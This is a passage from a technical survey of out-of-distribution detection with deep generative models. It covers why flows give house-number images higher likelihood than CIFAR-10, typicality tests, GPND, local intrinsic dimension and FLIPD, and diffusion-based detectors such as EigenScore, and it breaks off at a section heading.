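A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so the difference of 1.075 bits per dimension amounts to about 2,290 nats per image. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows barely changed this difference. Stopping training early would not have helped either, because SVHN had the higher likelihood throughout.

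*Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2020) reports AUROCs for the same pair of datasets. When low likelihood was used to flag OOD images, Glow trained on CIFAR-10 had an AUROC of 0.055 and RealNVP, another flow, had 0.060. Reversing the score would raise both to about 0.94, but the reversed score would fail for flows trained on SVHN. Those flows correctly assigned lower likelihood to CIFAR-10, with AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.984 under the original score.

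Kamkari and colleagues found that diffusion models show the same reversal as older flows. They also found that a flow trained on FashionMNIST assigned notably lower likelihood to its own generated samples than to MNIST digits.

### Which term causes the reversal

Nalisnick and colleagues plotted the two terms of Glow's log-likelihood separately. The latent density was slightly lower for SVHN than for CIFAR-10, as an OOD score should be. The volume term was clearly higher for SVHN and outweighed the difference in latent density.

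Local scaling was therefore lower for the SVHN images. The average difference in local scaling must exceed the 2,290-nat difference in total log-likelihood, because the latent term differs in the opposite direction. Averaged over 3,072 directions, a difference that large means the generator's typical stretch factor was less than half as large near an SVHN image as near a CIFAR-10 image. A detector should do well here if it flags low local scaling, but would fail badly if it flagged high local scaling instead.

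To test whether the volume term caused the reversal, Nalisnick and colleagues trained a version of Glow that changes volume by the same factor for every image, so its local scaling cannot distinguish any two inputs. SVHN still had higher likelihood than CIFAR-10. The reversal can therefore occur without varying local scaling, even though local scaling accounts for it in the ordinary flow.

Their explanation for the constant-volume case concerns the variance of the data:

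1. Approximate the log-likelihood by a quadratic function around the average image.
2. Assume that both datasets have the same average image. (The averages for SVHN and CIFAR-10 differ by less than 38 of 256 brightness levels at every pixel.)
3. The difference in average log-likelihood then depends only on the curvature of the log-likelihood and the difference in variance.

For the constant-volume flow, they obtain

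(12.3 α₁² + 6.5 α₂² + 14.5 α₃²) / (2σ²)

This is how much SVHN's average log-likelihood exceeds CIFAR-10's. The three numbers are how much CIFAR-10's variance exceeds SVHN's in the red, green and blue channels, summed over all pixels. The α values depend on the flow's weights, and σ² is the variance of the latents. No term can be negative, so the formula predicts the reversal for any weights. In their words, SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. As a check, they reduced the variance by moving pixel values towards mid-grey, and the likelihood of both datasets rose.

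A simple case shows the same effect. Suppose the training data have 3,072 independent Gaussian coordinates with variance 1, and the flow copies its latent to the output. Out-of-distribution data with the same mean but a variance of 0.25 have an average log-likelihood 1,152 nats higher than the training data. Local scaling is 0 everywhere, so its AUROC is 0.5.

However, the claim that the formula holds for any weights is too strong. In this kind of flow, a layer shifts some pixels by an amount that a neural network computes from the others. The derivation ignores the derivatives of these shifts, which can change the size and even the sign of the log-likelihood's curvature. The argument is therefore better as an explanation of a tendency than as a proof.

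### Flows learn to predict neighbouring pixels

Kirichenko and colleagues examined how an ordinary flow comes to have a high volume term for foreign images. RealNVP and Glow consist mainly of affine coupling layers. Each layer leaves one part of the image, a, unchanged and transforms the other part, b:

b → (b + t(a)) × exp(s(a))

Neural networks compute the shift t and the scale s from a. The layer adds the sum of the values of s to the volume term, so training favors large scales. But large scales also move the latent away from the origin, which lowers its density, unless b + t(a) is close to zero. The layer can therefore use a large s without greatly lowering the latent's density only if −t(a) predicts b accurately.

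For example, if neighbouring pixels predict a pixel to within about 0.02, the layer can multiply the remaining error by 50 and still produce a latent value of about 1. This adds ln 50, or 3.9, to the volume term. If the neighbours predict the pixel only to within 0.2, the layer can multiply the error by 5, which adds 1.6. In these flows, low local scaling largely means that pixels are easy to predict from other pixels, which can be equally true of images of house numbers and images of horses.

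Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on images of clothing and gave it handwritten digits to see whether this prediction depends on familiar content. They used a checkerboard mask, which hides every other pixel from the network that computes s and t. The network predicted the hidden pixels well in both datasets. The largest scales occurred in the background and in other patches of uniform colour.

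A second mechanism appeared when the mask hid half the image. A network trained on clothing should not be able to infer the top of a digit from the bottom, and the first layer did predict its half poorly. Later layers still predicted theirs almost perfectly, because the first layer had stored information about one half of the image in the other half, and the next layer used it.

Kirichenko and colleagues then made both mechanisms harder to use by forcing all information in the coupling layers' networks through a small number of values. On FashionMNIST, a bottleneck of 10 or 50 values gave clothing much higher likelihood than digits, because the likelihood of the digits fell while that of the clothing barely changed. On celebrity faces, the same method reduced the reversal but did not remove it.

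These interventions are stronger evidence than the visualisations because they test the effect of changing the suspected cause. They also show that architecture affects the order of the likelihoods even when the training data stay the same. However, Kirichenko and colleagues report total likelihoods for the modified flows, so the experiments do not isolate the change in local scaling.

Kirichenko and colleagues also showed that flows do not simply lack the capacity to tell datasets apart. Flows explicitly trained to give a second dataset low likelihood separated it clearly from the first. The improvement did not extend to other unfamiliar data. A flow trained to give celebrity faces low likelihood still gave SVHN about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10.

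### Likelihoods that are too high

One explanation for these failures is that flagging only low likelihoods was the wrong test. In the Gaussian example above, the most likely image is the all-zero one, but the model almost never generates anything close to it. Nearly all its samples lie about √3,072, or 55, from the origin, because there is far more volume at that distance. Their log-likelihoods vary by only about 39 nats around the average. The low-variance foreign data are 1,152 nats above that average, so a test that also flags unusually high values would easily detect them.

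The typical set consists of the samples whose log-likelihood is close to the model's average. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, turn this idea into a test:

1. They compute the average log-likelihood of the training images.
2. They draw many batches of M images from a validation set and record how far each batch's average is from the training average.
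3. They set the threshold so that 99% of these batches fall below it.
4. They flag a new batch if its average is further from the training average than the threshold, in either direction.

They compared this test with a modified version of an earlier method that uses only the latent's distance from the origin, and so omits the volume term. This is the closest these benchmarks come to removing local scaling from a density. The table gives the share of out-of-distribution batches each test flagged when using Glow.

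| Training data | Foreign data | Full likelihood, M = 2 | Latent only, M = 2 | Full likelihood, M = 10 | Latent only, M = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 9% | 100% | 19% |
| CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | 64% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| FashionMNIST | NotMNIST (letters) | 8% | 96% | 69% | 100% |
| ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 0% | 100% | 2% |

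Including the volume term made a large difference for house numbers and handwritten digits, the two cases of the original reversal. Local scaling is informative about these images if the detector flags unusually low values. For NotMNIST and ImageNet, however, the latent density alone did better in small batches, perhaps because the two terms partly cancel. If the latent density is 500 nats lower than usual and the volume term is 450 nats higher, the total falls by only 50 nats. A detector that tested the terms separately would avoid this cancellation.

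Batch size also limits the result. With M = 2, the full test missed more than half of the SVHN batches, and users usually want to classify a single image. Kirichenko and colleagues object that batches of only familiar or only foreign images are unrealistic in most applications.

The test fails on some datasets at any batch size. With a Glow model trained on celebrity faces, CIFAR-10 images had an average likelihood closer to the training average than new celebrity faces did, so a threshold that rejected the CIFAR-10 images would also reject the faces. With a flow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with more categories.

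### Scoring the position and the residual separately

Flows use as many latent coordinates as pixels, so they have no reconstruction residual. An autoencoder does have one, and it can detect samples that local scaling cannot. Pidhorskyi, Almohsen and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Probabilistic Novelty Detection with Adversarial Autoencoders*, combine the two in a detector called GPND. They train an encoder and a decoder on familiar images, and use two additional networks to push the latents towards a Gaussian distribution and the decoded images towards realism. For a new image x, the procedure is as follows:

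1. The encoder assigns x a latent z, and the decoder produces the reconstruction G(z).
2. They compute the decoder's Jacobian at z and its singular value decomposition. This gives the singular values and the directions in image space along which the decoder can move the reconstruction.
3. They split x into a part along these directions, which are tangent to the learned manifold, and a part perpendicular to them (the normal part).
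4. The tangent score is p_Z(z) divided by the product of the singular values. Its logarithm is ln p_Z(z) − ψ(z), where ψ is local scaling. They estimate p_Z from the latents of the training images.
5. The normal score depends on the length r of the residual's normal part. They look up how common this length is in the training data and divide by the area of a sphere of radius r, because a residual of a given length can point in many directions.
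6. They multiply the two scores and flag x if the product is below a threshold.

If the manifold is again the horizontal axis of a plane, the samples (1, 0) and (1, 50) have the same latent and so the same tangent score. Their values of r are 0 and 50, so only the normal score distinguishes them.

In the main test, familiar images were MNIST digits of one class and OOD images were digits of the other classes. GPND had an AUROC of about 0.98, compared with about 0.93 for a plain autoencoder that used only the size of the residual. GPND added the tangent score but also had a better-trained decoder, so the difference of 0.05 combines both effects. When Pidhorskyi and colleagues kept the full score but removed the network that made the decoded images realistic, the AUROC fell to about 0.95. Roughly half of the improvement therefore came from that network, and the rest reflects both the new score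 and the remaining differences in training.

Pidhorskyi and colleagues also compared the parts of the score in a plot and judged the singular values essential to the tangent score, which did worse with p_Z alone. This directly supports using local scaling to correct the latent density for images of digits.

In the complete score, the residual has far more influence than the singular values. An MNIST image has 784 pixels and the latent has 16 coordinates, which leaves 768 normal directions. The area of a sphere in 768 dimensions grows as r⁷⁶⁷, where r is the residual's length, so doubling r lowers the log score by about 532 nats if both lengths are equally common. Doubling every singular value lowers it by 16 × ln 2, or about 11 nats.

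On larger datasets, GPND's results depended on whether the test images were resized or cropped. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, its AUROC was 0.965 for resized images from TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, but 0.901 for cropped ones. Pidhorskyi and colleagues did not test SVHN, so their results do not show whether the method avoids the best-known reversal. *Beyond the Known* (Asad, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) used the same linear approximation with a smaller network and also combined a probability with the reconstruction error.

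### Injective flows

An injective flow learns a density on a manifold with fewer dimensions than the sample space. Like an ordinary flow, it maps different latents to different samples, but it cannot produce every point in the sample space. Brehmer and Cranmer (2020) introduced a version called the manifold-learning flow in *Flows for simultaneous manifold learning and density estimation* and named OOD detection as one possible use. Their model projects a sample onto the learned manifold and then evaluates the density there. The projection also yields a residual, which is the difference between the sample and its projection.

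Brehmer and Cranmer argue against training such a model by maximum likelihood alone. Suppose that samples in a plane have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 0.1 vertically. The horizontal axis is clearly the better manifold, but projecting the samples onto the vertical axis squeezes them together, which raises their average log density by ln 100, or about 4.6. Maximum likelihood training would therefore result in the vertical axis, since the likelihood doesn't account for the large residuals.

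*Universal Joint Approximation of Manifolds and Densities by Simple Injective Flows* (2021) describes a two-phase remedy. The first phase learns the manifold. The second holds the manifold fixed and trains another flow to learn the distribution of the latents. The generator's local scaling does not change during the second phase, so it does not affect what that phase learns.

*Rectangular Flows for Manifold Learning* (Caterini and colleagues, 2021) instead addresses how to calculate the volume term. The Jacobian J has more rows than columns, so it has no determinant and the shortcuts for ordinary flows do not apply. The volume term requires the determinant of JᵀJ, as in the formula for local scaling. *Canonical normalizing flows for manifold learning* (2023) likewise adds a reconstruction error to the training loss to keep the manifold close to the data.

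Calculating the volume term better does not remove the need for the residual. An injective flow defines a density only on its manifold, so it must project any other sample onto the manifold before assigning a density, and the projection discards the sample's distance from the manifold.

### Features in place of pixels

If flows fail because they learn to predict pixels, one solution is to train them on something other than pixels. Kirichenko and colleagues passed images through EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet, and trained RealNVP on the resulting 1,792 features. The AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN rose from 0.060 to 0.733, and it exceeded 0.999 for the five other pairings of CIFAR-10, SVHN and celebrity faces.

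The density included a volume term in both experiments, so the term's presence cannot explain the improvement. The EfficientNet features can explain it, because the network had already learned to distinguish objects by training on labelled photographs. Kirichenko and colleagues point out that the reduction in dimensions is an unlikely explanation, since there are still more than half as many features as original pixel values.

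Recent detectors follow the same approach. *Multi-Flow* (2025), which detects defects in industrial products, trains its flow on features from a fixed network because flows had performed poorly on raw images. *Safeguarding AI in Medical Imaging* (2025) trains one on features from a medical image classifier. In both cases, the flow's Jacobian describes local scaling between latents and features rather than between latents and images, so success with these detectors would not support measuring local scaling in Stable Diffusion's decoder.

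Non-image data may also avoid the problem. Kirichenko and colleagues trained flows on one class of particle-physics measurements and tested them on another, with AUROCs between 0.71 and 0.88. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) starts from the premise that the reversal is rare in such tabular data.

Determining whether high or low scores indicate out-of-distribution inputs remains a practical difficulty. *FlowGuard* (2026), which uses a flow to detect attacks on the security systems of energy networks, states that users must calibrate this direction for their own data and model. In its own setting, low likelihood indicates a possible attack. *Local Diagnostics of Continuous Normalizing Flow for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes flows as weaker than models built specifically to discriminate, and proposes examining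 parts of a flow instead of its total likelihood.

Local scaling contributed to the typicality test's success on house numbers and digits, where the latent alone detected little, and to the improvement in GPND's tangent score. The large gain on CIFAR-10 against SVHN came from the features, and the residual made it possible to detect samples off the manifold. In the flows where local scaling helped detect out-of-distribution images, it was unusually low for those images, so a detector that flagged high values would have missed them.

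## Benchmark results for local dimension

A flow trained on photographs of animals and vehicles assigns high likelihood to images of house numbers but never generates them. Kamkari and colleagues attribute this to the dimension of the region where those images lie, and combine that dimension with the likelihood in a detector. Their results are the main benchmark evidence on any form of local rank.

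The local intrinsic dimension, or local dimension, of a sample is the dimension of the learned manifold around that sample. In a density model, it is the number of directions in which the high-density region extends from the sample.

### High density with little probability

The probability of a region is its average density multiplied by its volume, so a region with high density can still have low probability if its volume is tiny. Kamkari and colleagues illustrate this with a three-dimensional model made up of two Gaussian distributions that are far apart. The table shows the calculations for their example with standard deviations of 1 and 0.001.

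| | In-distribution region | OOD region |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviations | 1, 1, 0.001 | 0.001, 1, 0.001 |
| Local dimension | 2 | 1 |
| Share of samples | 99% | 1% |
| Density at the centre | 63 | 635 |

The in-distribution region is a thin sheet, and the OOD region is a thin thread. The density at the centre of the thread is about ten times as high as in the sheet, but only one sample in a hundred comes from the thread, because it has about a thousandth of the sheet's volume.

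Images have far more directions, so the differences can be much larger. Suppose the OOD region is ten times narrower than the in-distribution region in each of 100 directions and equally wide in the rest. Its volume is smaller by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰. A model could give the OOD region a probability of 10⁻⁵⁰, so low that no one would ever see a sample from it, and its density would still be 10⁵⁰ times that of the in-distribution region.

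Local dimension also determines how fast the probability inside a small ball grows with its radius. Once the radius exceeds 0.001, doubling the radius roughly quadruples the probability inside a ball on the sheet but doubles it on the thread. At a radius of 0.0001, a ball at the centre of the thread holds about ten times as much probability as one at the centre of the sheet. At a radius of 0.1, the ball on the thread holds about a sixth as much as the one on the sheet.

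This explains why the reversal occurs when the foreign images are simpler than the training images. If a foreign region had high density and more dimensions than the training data, it would hold a lot of probability, and the model would generate images from it. The argument does not explain why the density rises on house numbers. For flows, Kamkari and colleagues explain this with Kirichenko and colleagues' finding that the model learns to predict neighbouring pixels. They also assume that the training and foreign images lie on manifolds that do not overlap.

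### Estimating the dimension

A flow is invertible, so the exact rank of its Jacobian always equals the number of pixel values. Kamkari and colleagues therefore count the singular values above a small cutoff. This thresholded rank differs from the entropy-based local rank that Humayun and colleagues use. The count is closely related to the likelihood, because tiny singular values reduce the count and lower local scaling, which raises the likelihood.

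For diffusion models, they adapt a method that Stanczuk, Deveney and colleagues (2022) proposed in *Your diffusion model secretly knows the dimension of the data manifold*. They make noisy copies of the image, more than it has pixel values, and collect the scores (the gradients of the log density) at those copies in a matrix. To estimate the local dimension, they count the matrix's singular values above a cutoff and subtract the count from the number of pixel values. Rogel Garcia and colleagues' dimension estimates for robot arms rest on the same idea.

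Both estimates depend on the cutoff, as did Choi and colleagues' dimension estimates for StyleGAN2. Kamkari and colleagues found no single cutoff that worked well for every dataset, so they calibrated it on training images. They estimated the average dimension of the training data with local principal component analysis, which measures how many directions an image's nearest neighbours span. They then adjusted the cutoff until the model's average estimate for 80 random training images matched that dimension.

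Calibrating the cutoff matters much more for some pairs of datasets than for others. For a flow trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on SVHN, the detector's AUROC was 0.936 with the calibrated cutoff but only 0.730 and 0.737 with two fixed ones. For FashionMNIST against MNIST, the fixed cutoffs did slightly better (0.961 and 0.957, versus 0.951). Calibrating this way requires the training images, so someone who downloaded a model without them could not do it.

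### The dual-threshold rule

The detector accepts an image only if its log-likelihood and its local dimension both exceed their thresholds. Like an ordinary likelihood test, it rejects images with low likelihood. It also rejects images with high likelihood and low dimension, because the region around such an image should hold little probability despite the high density there.

The table compares the AUROC of this rule with that of likelihood alone, where low likelihood indicates an OOD image. EMNIST is a collection of handwritten characters.

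| Training data | Foreign data | Flow, likelihood | Flow, dual rule | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, dual rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.521 | 0.562 | 0.528 | 0.560 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.146 | 0.949 | 0.087 | 0.747 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
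| FashionMNIST | EMNIST | 0.394 | 0.596 | 0.339 | 0.568 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

The rule performs well where likelihood fails worst, and still performs well where likelihood already did. It helps little when the datasets have similar complexity. With models trained on CIFAR-10, its AUROC is about 0.56 for CIFAR-100 and, for both types of model, below 0.5 for a reduced version of ImageNet.

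Kamkari and colleagues also compared the dual rule with other detectors on eight pairs of datasets. One baseline adds noise to an image, lets the diffusion model reconstruct it, and measures the difference with a separate pre-trained network. The dual rule beat this baseline on five of the eight pairs, but both had an average AUROC of 0.931. A normalised autoencoder, which its designers built for OOD detection, accepting somewhat lower image quality, averaged 0.96. Much of its advantage came from CIFAR-10 against CelebA, where it scored 0.887 and the dual rule scored about 0.65.

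### How much each threshold contributes

In scatter plots for flows trained on clothing or on digits, in-distribution and OOD images overlap in likelihood alone and in dimension alone, but separate clearly when both are considered together. An ablation shows how the dual rule uses the two measurements. The dimension column gives the AUROC for identifying OOD images by low dimension alone.

| Model | Training data | Foreign data | Likelihood alone | Dimension alone | Dual rule |
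|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.951 |
| Flow | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 1.000 | 0.006 | 1.000 |
| Flow | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.936 |
| Flow | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.014 | 0.987 |
| Diffusion | FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.240 | 0.912 | 0.912 |
| Diffusion | MNIST | FashionMNIST | 0.996 | 0.004 | 0.996 |
| Diffusion | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.064 | 0.944 | 0.944 |
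| Diffusion | SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.996 | 0.005 | 0.996 |

In every row, the dual rule has the same AUROC as the better of the two single scores, so the second threshold does not improve on that score for a given pair of datasets. It matters when the in-distribution and out-of-distribution datasets are swapped, because dimension alone then fails almost completely.

The way Kamkari and colleagues calculate the AUROC contributes to this pattern. They try 500,000 pairs of thresholds, and at each false-alarm rate they keep the pair that catches the most OOD images. A pair can include a threshold so low that it never rejects anything, which leaves a detector based on the other measurement alone. The reported AUROC therefore assumes that the user can choose the best thresholds for each OOD dataset, which is impossible without OOD images.

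If the local dimensions of familiar and foreign images follow bell curves of equal width, a rough calculation from the AUROC of 0.936 shows that a dimension threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate catches about 81% of the foreign images. A user who does not know in advance which measurement will help might instead split the 10% between the two, setting the dimension and likelihood thresholds to reject 5% of familiar images each. The dimension threshold then catches about 69%, and the likelihood threshold adds almost nothing for house numbers. This is still far better than likelihood alone, but the AUROC does not reflect the drop from 81% to 69%.

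Reversing the likelihood score would give the flow an AUROC of 0.937 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, about the same as the dual rule. In that case, local dimension has the advantage of providing a reason, before anyone has seen the foreign images, to reject some images with high likelihood. For the diffusion model trained on FashionMNIST, dimension also separates the groups better, with an AUROC of 0.912 for MNIST, compared with 0.760 for the reversed likelihood.

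Using two thresholds does not by itself explain the improvement. When Kamkari and colleagues replaced the flow's local dimension with the length of the gradient of the log density, another measure of how sharply the density peaks, the AUROC fell to 0.722 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN and 0.516 for FashionMNIST against MNIST.

### Generated images as a reference

Kamkari and colleagues repeated the tests with the model's own samples in place of real in-distribution images, which rules out a poor fit to the training data as the cause of the reversal. For flows trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.014 with likelihood alone to 0.950 with the dual rule.

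The results for a flow trained on MNIST imply that real test digits had the lowest local dimension, followed by clothing images and then generated digits. Clothing almost always had a higher dimension than real digits, since dimension alone had an AUROC of 0.006. But the dual rule separated generated digits from clothing with an AUROC of 0.999 even though clothing had higher likelihood, so clothing must have had a lower dimension than generated digits. A user who set the dimension threshold with generated digits would therefore reject almost every real digit.

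### Low dimension and high rank as warnings

High local rank indicated broken images on the plane through Stable Diffusion's latents, whereas low dimension indicates out-of-distribution images here. (Humayun and colleagues did not report a direction for chest X-rays.) Both can be true, partly because out-of-distribution data can be simpler or more complex than the training data. House numbers have a lower dimension than CIFAR-10 images, whether the model is trained on CIFAR-10 or on the house numbers in SVHN. The dual rule relies on its likelihood threshold to detect high-dimensional out-of-distribution images, such as CIFAR-10 images in the SVHN model. Humayun and colleagues measured only the decoder, which has no likelihood threshold.

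The direction also depends on whether the model has concentrated density around the foreign sample. An unusually low dimension requires a thin ridge of density there, like the thread in the example. Far from any such ridge, the estimated dimension tends to be high, as it was for unseen robot-arm configurations when the model had little training data.

Thresholded rank and effective rank can move in opposite directions. Suppose the decoder has singular values of 5, 1, 1 and 1 at an ordinary latent, and four singular values of 0.05 at a remote latent where it is nearly flat. With a cutoff of 0.1, the thresholded rank falls from 4 to 0. The effective rank rises from 2.93 to 4, because the stretching is weaker but more even. Local scaling falls from 1.6 to −12. Humayun and colleagues found lower scaling and higher effective rank on the plane, and the thresholded rank at the same latents might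 have fallen.

### FLIPD

The matrix of scores is slow to compute and often gives poor estimates. Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric View of Data Complexity*, introduced an estimator called FLIPD that needs neither the matrix nor a cutoff. Suppose the data lie on a d-dimensional manifold in a space of D dimensions:

1. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ spreads the probability over a thickness of about σ in each of the D − d perpendicular directions.
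2. The density at a point on the manifold is then roughly proportional to 1/σ^(D − d). Halving the noise multiplies it by 2^(D − d).
3. A plot of the log density against ln σ therefore has a slope of d − D. Adding D to the slope gives the dimension.

An earlier method trained a separate flow for each noise level to measure this slope. A diffusion model already covers every noise level, and the Fokker–Planck equation, which describes how its density changes as noise increases, gives the slope directly. If the model adds noise without also shrinking the sample, the estimate is

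local dimension ≈ D + σ² (tr ∇s + |s|²)

where s is the score at the sample and tr ∇s is the sum of the diagonal entries of the score's Jacobian.

For data along a horizontal line in the plane and σ = 0.1, moving up by a small distance changes the vertical component of the score by −100 times that distance. Moving along the line hardly changes the score. On the line itself the score is close to zero, so the estimate is 2 + 0.01 × (−100) = 1, the correct dimension.

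The formula assumes that the sample lies on the manifold. At a distance y from the line, the score has length y/σ², which adds (y/σ)² to the estimate. A point 0.3 above the line gets an estimate of 10, although the plane has two dimensions. With an ideal score, FLIPD is therefore high for a sample off the manifold and low only where the model's density has a ridge.

On mixtures with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in an 800-dimensional space, FLIPD's average error was 14.3. The score-matrix method's was 715 because its estimates were close to the full 800. It also ranked the samples poorly, with a concordance index of 0.34, compared with a perfect 1.00 for FLIPD. Kamkari and colleagues acknowledge that their diffusion estimates for images differ greatly from those of established methods, but suggest that the dual rule works anyway because only the ranking matters. The poor ranking in this benchmark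 weakens that defence, although Kamkari and colleagues calibrated the cutoff, while the benchmark used the original settings.

FLIPD is also much faster. For one CIFAR-10 or SVHN image it took 0.13 seconds, compared with 10.8 for the score matrix. For one image in Stable Diffusion's latent space, it took 0.2 seconds, while building the score matrix took about two and a half hours.

FLIPD's estimates for images depend on the network. To choose the noise level, Kamkari and colleagues computed FLIPD at 50 levels and looked for a "knee", where the estimate flattens out. With simple fully connected networks, this gave average dimensions of about 130 for MNIST and 170 for FashionMNIST. With UNets, the convolutional networks common in image diffusion models, it did not give sensible values, so they set the noise level by hand. The resulting estimates still ranked plain images below detailed ones,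 in line with their compressed file sizes. They hoped FLIPD could be used for OOD detection but had not established that it could.

### Errors that grow with the number of pixels

The original proof that FLIPD converges to the true dimension covered only flat manifolds. Leung, Hosseinzadeh and Loaiza-Ganem (2025), in *On Convolutions, Intrinsic Dimension, and Diffusion Models*, prove convergence under more realistic assumptions. Their proof applies as the noise shrinks towards zero, but users have to choose a positive noise level. *Minimax Rate for Diffusion-Guided Local Intrinsic Dimension Estimation based on Fokker-Planck Equation* (2026) analyses how fast the error shrinks with the noise and how hard FLIPD is to estimate from a finite sample. According to the paper, a learned score can introduce further errors.

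One problem with low noise is that real data have some thickness, for example because cameras add noise of their own. Yeats, Jacobson and colleagues (2025) prove in *A Connection Between Score Matching and Local Intrinsic Dimension* that the average denoising loss is at least

d + (D − d) × τ² / (σ² + τ²)

where τ is the thickness, and they derive a similar bound for FLIPD. Take a manifold with 100 dimensions in the 3,072-dimensional space of CIFAR-10 images. If its thickness is a tenth of the noise, the bound is about 129. If the two are equal, it is 1,586. This may be one reason why *FiGuRO* (2026) found FLIPD estimates inflated at low noise. Another may be that its fully connected networks were too simple to fit complex manifolds, which also biases the estimates upwards.

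Yeats and colleagues propose using the denoising loss as an estimate of local dimension. A good denoiser can remove noise perpendicular to the manifold but cannot distinguish noise along the manifold from real variation, so each direction along the manifold adds about 1 to the loss. On five known manifolds, this estimate had an average error of 3.22 with transformer networks, compared with 4.32 for FLIPD, at the noise level where both were most accurate.

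A learned score can have a small error in every direction, and FLIPD adds these errors up. In *Local Hessian Spectral Filtering for Robust Intrinsic Dimension Estimation*, Osada (2026) trained diffusion models on curved manifolds with 10, 80 and 200 dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space. FLIPD's average error was 1,241, more than twelve times the average true dimension. The score-matrix method's error was 2,986, so it counted nearly every direction as part of the manifold.

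Osada's alternative, the Local Hessian Spectral Dimension (LHSD), had an error of 5.2. It uses the Hessian of the negative log density, whose eigenvalues are near 0 along the manifold and near 1/σ² perpendicular to it. Each eigenvalue λ contributes

1 / (1 + (|λ| / κ)⁴), with κ = 0.1/σ²

to the estimate. A direction along the manifold contributes about 1, and a perpendicular one about 0.0001. If the network underestimates the perpendicular eigenvalues by 10%, almost 3,000 perpendicular directions add about 300 to FLIPD but only about 0.15 to LHSD. In practice, LHSD approximates the sum without computing every eigenvalue.

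One of Osada's six experiments bears on the dual rule, although none of them tests OOD detection. It compared images that a CIFAR-10 diffusion model had memorised with other generated images of similar complexity. The memorised images had clearly lower dimensions, which separated them from the others with an AUROC of 0.9987. A detector that treats low dimension as a sign of foreign data would tend to flag these near-copies of training images. The dual rule would tend to do so despite their high likelihood, because it accepts an input only when both likelihood and dimension are high.

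### Later work on detection

Kamkari and colleagues expected better dimension estimates to improve their detector for diffusion models. That is plausible, since the old estimates were so poor, but more accurate estimates do not always improve detection. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) reports that a mixture of Gaussians fitted to ImageNet features became steadily better at detecting OOD inputs as its covariance was made less accurate. This test used likelihood, not dimension, so it is a reason to question the assumption that accuracy improves detection, but not evidence against LHSD.

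Work on classifier features also suggests that local dimension needs to be combined with another measure. *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (2025) studies detectors that measure how far an input's features lie from the average of each class, relative to the spread of the features. Neither local dimension nor the compactness of the classes was enough to explain how well these detectors worked. Detection tended to be better when the product of local dimension and a measure of within-class spread was lower. This result comes from comparing whole models, not individual inputs.

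*The Signal in the Noise* (2026) lists the pairing of likelihood and local dimension among several attempts to make likelihood work for out-of-distribution detection. Its own method tests whether an input's latent noise follows the expected distribution. *DUO* (2026) evaluates likelihood-based and diffusion-based detectors on 12 dataset pairs from CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA. It reports the highest average AUROC for its own detector, which combines two measurements from a diffusion model.

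## Benchmark results for the local response of diffusion models

Several recent detectors measure how much a diffusion model's output changes when its input changes slightly. Some of them use the eigenvalues of the denoiser's Jacobian, which makes them the closest relatives of local scaling and local rank with results on standard OOD benchmarks. (Detectors based on gradients with respect to the network's weights measure something else, namely how the output changes when the network changes.)

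### EigenScore

In *EigenScore*, Shoushtari, Wang and colleagues (2025) add noise to an image x and measure how much uncertainty about x remains given the noisy image y. They represent this uncertainty by the covariance matrix Cov(x | y), which for an ideal denoiser equals the denoiser's Jacobian multiplied by the noise variance. They expect its largest eigenvalues to be higher for OOD images, so they always treat a high score as a sign of an OOD image.

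For an image of 32 by 32 pixels, the Jacobian has about 9.4 million entries. EigenScore estimates the leading eigenvalues without computing it:

1. Add noise to the image to get y, and pick three random directions.
2. For each direction v, run the denoiser at y + cv and y − cv, where c is small, and divide the difference between the outputs by 2c. The result approximates the Jacobian multiplied by v.
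3. Make the three resulting vectors perpendicular and of unit length, and use them as the new directions. Each round stretches the strongest components most, so the directions turn towards the leading eigenvectors.
4. After the last round, multiply the length of each result by the noise variance to get an eigenvalue, and add up the three eigenvalues.
5. Repeat for 20 draws of noise at each of several noise levels. Standardise the values at each level using the training images, and add them up.

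This takes about 7,000 runs of the network and 9.5 seconds per image, according to *DUO*.

Shoushtari and colleagues trained a denoiser on each of CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and CelebA, and tested each one against the other three datasets, with 500 in-distribution and 500 out-of-distribution images per test. EigenScore's average AUROC was 0.869, compared with 0.817 for the best baseline, DDPM-OOD, which scores an image by how well a diffusion model reconstructs it.

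The hardest pairings were between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain similar photographs. With CIFAR-10 as the training data, EigenScore reached 0.884, and no baseline exceeded 0.618. With CIFAR-100 as the training data, EigenScore reached 0.652. A score that depended only on the image would have dropped to 0.116 after this swap, so EigenScore reflects what the denoiser learned.

### Noise levels chosen with OOD images

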